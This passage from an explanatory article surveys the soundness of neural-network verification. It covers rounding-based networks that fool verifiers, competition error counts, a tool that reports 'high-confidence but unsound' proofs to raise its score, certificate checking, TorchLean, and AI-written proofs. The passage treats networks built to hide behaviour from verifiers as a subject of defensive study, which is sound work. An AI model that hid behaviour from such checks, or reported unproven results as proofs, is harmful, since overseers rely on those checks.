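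In 2025 Attila Szász and colleagues pointed out that a verifier's limits can miss the computer's actual output even if the verifier rounds them outwards so that they always contain the exact result. For the network above, such a verifier would compute limits of 0.5 and 1, which contain the exact result but not the 0 that the computer outputs. The output can also change with the order of operations. If a program combines the two large constants first, they cancel and $y$ equals $x$ again. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on the order or precision of the calculation, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to them.

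How much this matters depends on where the network comes from. When a computer adds $n$ products $w_j x_j$ in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about

$$n \times 6 \times 10^{-8} \times \sum_j |w_j x_j|,$$

whatever the order. For a neuron with 50 inputs whose products have sizes adding up to 100, that is 0.0003. Later layers can amplify the error, but for a small network with moderate weights, engineers can often cover it by proving the property with a margin. For the network with the huge constants, the formula gives an error of about 2, which correctly warns that the proof is worthless. The danger is therefore greatest for borderline properties and for networks from a supplier who may have hidden something in them. In deep networks, the safe margin may be too large to be useful, and Szász and colleagues argue that reliable bounds on what the computer really outputs are much harder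 to compute.

Rounding also caused a practical problem for VNN-COMP. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it broke the specification's constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to lie exactly within the specified region and ran the network on it with one fixed version of the ONNX software. If the output met the counterexample's conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not penalise tools that had reported a proof. The organisers concede that the verdict on the closest cases still depends on the software they chose.

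### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is itself a large program with bugs. Ladner and colleagues count the cases where a tool gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample.

| Tool | Cases settled | Incorrect, or counterexample missing |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
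| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. The numbers don't show how many false proofs there were. Agate's developer, for example, reports that a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples the tool wrote out, which is much less dangerous than producing false proofs.

The table may also miss some false proofs. The organisers notice one only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. Agreement between tools is weaker evidence when they share code. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, so a mistake in it could lead both to the same false proof.

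Because the scoring deducts 15 times as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a correct one, reporting "proved" without a proof raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 93.75%. SobolBox does something like this. It searches for bad inputs and, if the results look safe enough, reports that the property holds. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". This may be sensible in a competition, but a regulator would not accept such an answer as proof.

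Two benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. SAT ReLU contains 100 logic puzzles, and the organisers know which half have solutions. SoundnessBench has 60 cases, some with deliberately hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with standard searches. A verifier that reports a proof for a case with a hidden counterexample must contain an error. Passing these tests makes a verifier more credible but doesn't prove that it is free of errors.

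A better solution is for the verifier to output a proof that a small, separate program can check. Take the network from earlier that computes $y = |x|$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and the property $y \le 1.5$. The verifier splits on the first neuron. In the case where it is active, $x \ge 0$ and the second neuron is inactive, so a counterexample would have to satisfy

$$y - x = 0, \qquad x \le 1, \qquad -y < -1.5.$$

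Adding the three lines gives $0 < -0.5$, which is impossible. The verifier only has to record that each line has weight 1 in the sum. A similar entry covers the other case. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable weights exist for any set of linear constraints without a solution. In 2022 Omri Isac and colleagues used this to make the verifier Marabou produce proofs. The checker needs no search strategy or graphics processor, and it can calculate with exact fractions.

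The drawback is the length of the proof. If a verifier needs a million cases and records 300 weights for each, the checker has to process 300 million numbers. Ladner and colleagues call such proofs a long-term goal for the competition, so entrants don't have to provide them yet. A proof of this kind also would not check the translation, because it concerns the network as the verifier received it.

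### One language for the requirement

Translation errors often arise because developers write the same requirement several times. Cordeiro and colleagues report that training and verification have used different versions of even local robustness. One version requires the label to stay the same, and another allows the scores to change by at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$ for each score, a change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) stays within the limit but changes the label, while a change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) keeps the label but exceeds the limit. A developer who trains for one version and verifies the other may get a disappointing result without knowing why.

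CAISAR and Vehicle let people write the requirement once, in a language closer to mathematics, and the tools generate the low-level files from it. In both, the requirement can refer directly to a data set, so one short definition covers robustness around every image in that set.

CAISAR builds on WhyML, an existing language for verifying ordinary programs. It can send a specification to many verifiers and handle several networks at once, but its types don't record the sizes of lists and images, so a size mismatch may appear only when the program runs. Vehicle records sizes and rejects a mismatch before verification starts. It can also pass a proven property on to a proof assistant, as Daggitt and colleagues did for the car in a cross-wind, but it supports far fewer verifiers and can't combine them.

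These languages reduce the work and make requirements easier to read, but the later steps remain because both tools still pass the network to a verifier as an exported file.

### Networks inside a proof assistant

A more thorough solution is to define the network inside a proof assistant, so that execution and proofs use the same definition. Researchers have done this for small networks in Isabelle and in Rocq (formerly called Coq). TorchLean, from Anima Anandkumar's group at Caltech, is a much broader attempt in Lean. Its co-authors include Huan Zhang and Xiangru Zhong, who lead the α,β-CROWN team.

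In TorchLean, developers build and train networks with commands that resemble PyTorch. The program turns the network into a graph $G$, a list of operations in which each uses only the inputs and earlier results. George and colleagues give every operation a mathematical definition, so the graph as a whole defines a function. They write

$$[\![G]\!]_{\mathbb{R}}, \qquad [\![G]\!]_{\text{Float32}}, \qquad [\![G]\!]_{\text{Interval}}$$

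for that function in exact numbers, in 32-bit arithmetic and in intervals. For the network with the huge constants, the first gives $x$ and the second gives 0. The difference that invalidated the earlier proof is now a statement that people can write down and prove in Lean.

TorchLean also makes the size of each list or image part of its type. If someone connects a layer with five outputs to one that takes four inputs, Lean rejects the program before it runs. PyTorch sometimes stretches the smaller of two mismatched objects to fit, which can hide a mistake. TorchLean makes this stretching an explicit operation with its own definition.

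George and colleagues prove that the program's backward pass computes the true derivative of the function defined by any well-formed graph whose individual operations have correct derivatives. This matters for networks that have to satisfy a differential equation, and would matter for safety certificates that involve derivatives. The condition on the operations is restrictive, since ReLU has no derivative at zero.

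For safety properties, TorchLean can compute interval bounds and CROWN's linear bounds itself. It can also check an outside tool's certificate against the graph. Because of this check, an error in that tool may waste time but can't produce a false theorem.

Several things remain on trust:

- Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, and the definitions of the operations.
- The code that runs on graphics processors. TorchLean calls it through marked interfaces, and George and colleagues state plainly that they haven't verified it.
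- Any conversion from an existing PyTorch model, if the deployed system continues to run PyTorch.

A proof about a network's finished weights holds however they were produced, so training can use unverified code. But when the network runs in a moving car, a faulty GPU routine could make its output differ from what the theorem describes. For a network trained elsewhere, TorchLean replaces the translation from PyTorch to ONNX with one from PyTorch to Lean. Lean gives the translated network an exact meaning, but the translation still needs checking.

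TorchLean also cannot yet replace the fastest verifiers. Its developers tested it on robustness, control and physics examples and on selected parts of VNN-COMP benchmarks, but did not enter it in the 2026 competition. The most promising approach is to run the search on a graphics processor with a tool such as α,β-CROWN, then check the result in Lean.

### Replacing the network with something readable

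Developers can also translate the network into a form that is easy to analyse, and use the translation instead. In 2018 Osbert Bastani and colleagues presented VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network. A tree chooses an action through a short series of tests, such as whether a pole leans more than two degrees to the right.

VIPER lets the current tree act, asks the network what it would have done in each state that the tree reached, and trains a new tree on the answers. A tree can't copy everything, so VIPER gives each state a weight,

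$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a).$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the network predicts after action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the total it predicts if it chooses the action itself. On an open road, the best action might be worth 100 and the worst 99, so the weight is 1. Just before a wall, braking might be worth 100 and accelerating −1,000, so the weight is 1,100. The tree therefore learns to copy the network most closely where a mistake would be serious.

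With this method, Bastani and colleagues obtained a tree that provably never loses a simple version of the game Pong, and another that provably keeps a pole balanced on a cart. Both performed as well as the original networks. Because the tree replaces the network as the controller, it doesn't have to copy the network exactly. However, the approach depends on having a few meaningful inputs. A tree that received camera images would have to test single pixels, which would make it of little use to a person or a verifier.

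Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) left the network unchanged and used an understanding of how it works to shorten the proof. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, running a network on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) inputs proves its exact accuracy. But the researchers had found that the networks pay most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof that follows these steps needs far fewer calculations because it can treat many lists together.

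"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" reports that shorter proofs needed a better understanding of the network, and that a more accurate understanding gave stronger guarantees. One obstacle is that the networks contain small errors with no visible pattern, and a short proof has to assume that these all add up in the worst possible way. For a language model with 50,000 possible tokens and a text of 1,000 tokens, a short proof would be the only option, because nobody could check all $50{,}000^{1{,}000}$ inputs. Such a model also has many more layers in which the errors can accumulate.

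### Proofs written by AI

People used to write most formal definitions and proofs by hand, so large projects took an enormous amount of labor. AI has greatly reduced it. In February 2026, Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification, translated all 1,276 statements of a logic textbook from Rocq to Lean. It reports that this took about two person-days of human work and estimates that it would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand. Anthropic reports that its model Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean.

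Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the collaboration between the two companies that produced the 180 million lines of security proofs for 123 open-source libraries. As Smith notes, the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on huge numbers of random inputs to find crashes. Each test's entry point is a small program that passes the input to the library.

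The project turned these tests into specifications. The property, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), is that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could never cover all of these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits.

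The proofs are written in Rocq, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions takes about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat. It also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows its published standard.

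For most of the libraries, the proofs rule out crashes but not wrong answers. They cover only the tested entry points, and they assume a mathematical model of the Linux system and of RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor. Most laptops and servers have x86 processors, which run different machine code. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a proof that covers a complete x86 program running under Linux, and notes that x86 is notably harder to model.

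In November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved more demanding properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. Among other things, they proved that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages, and that the protocol can become secure again after such a theft. Their system, from Google DeepMind, works in three stages:

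1. An AI agent writes specifications in Lean under human guidance.
2. A formal model defines what each instruction of the AArch64 processor does. Most phones have processors of this type.
3. Other agents search for proofs without human help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

Nobody needs to read the roughly 6.5 million lines of proof, but people do have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which one person could read in less than seven weeks at 100 lines an hour. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved all this about the unmodified machine code, so they don't have to assume that the compiler is correct or that someone copied the program faithfully into Lean.

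Not all AI-written proofs have this advantage. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic developer asked Claude to write a Lean version of an existing program and got 16 code changes that fixed bugs. They consider the bugs real and the method valuable, but point out that a proof about the Lean version doesn't show that the original is correct. Like the ONNX file, the Lean version is a translation. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in arguing that experts are still needed. But Keles (2026), who is also optimistic about the technology, doesn't assume in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a formally verified system is correct.

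### What carries over to trained weights

Much of the software around a network is ordinary code, and these methods apply to it directly. Regardless of the network's size, AI could help verify the program that reads a sensor, the monitor that switches to a backup controller, or the program that checks a verifier's proofs. It could also write the argument that links the network's contract to the motion of a car.

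The same approach could also close most of the gap between PyTorch and the running system. Engineers could take the compiled program with its weights and prove what the processor will output, instead of exporting the network. The processor model would specify the order of operations, the rounding and the padding. This seems realistic for a small controller on a simple chip, but it is much harder for graphics processors, whose code even TorchLean assumes is correct without proof.

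A programmer usually has a reason why a loop never runs past the end of a list, and an AI system can find that reason in the code and turn it into a proof. Trained weights are different because nobody chose them individually for a reason. Unless researchers discover some structure in the network, as Gross and colleagues did in their small transformers, a verifier has to work through cases, which takes computation rather than human labour. AI can write better verifiers, but so far this search still takes a lot of computation for large networks.

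Specifications don't carry over easily from conventional software to neural networks either. Everybody agrees that a software library should not crash, and the Signal protocol has a precise public description. The inference code of a driving network can meet the same requirement as the library and still steer the car into a wall.

Failures are also harder to repair in a network than in ordinary code. Claude could fix a buffer overflow it found by changing a few lines, then prove the corrected program safe. If a verifier finds that a network ignores certain stop signs, developers usually have to retrain the network and repeat every proof about it.
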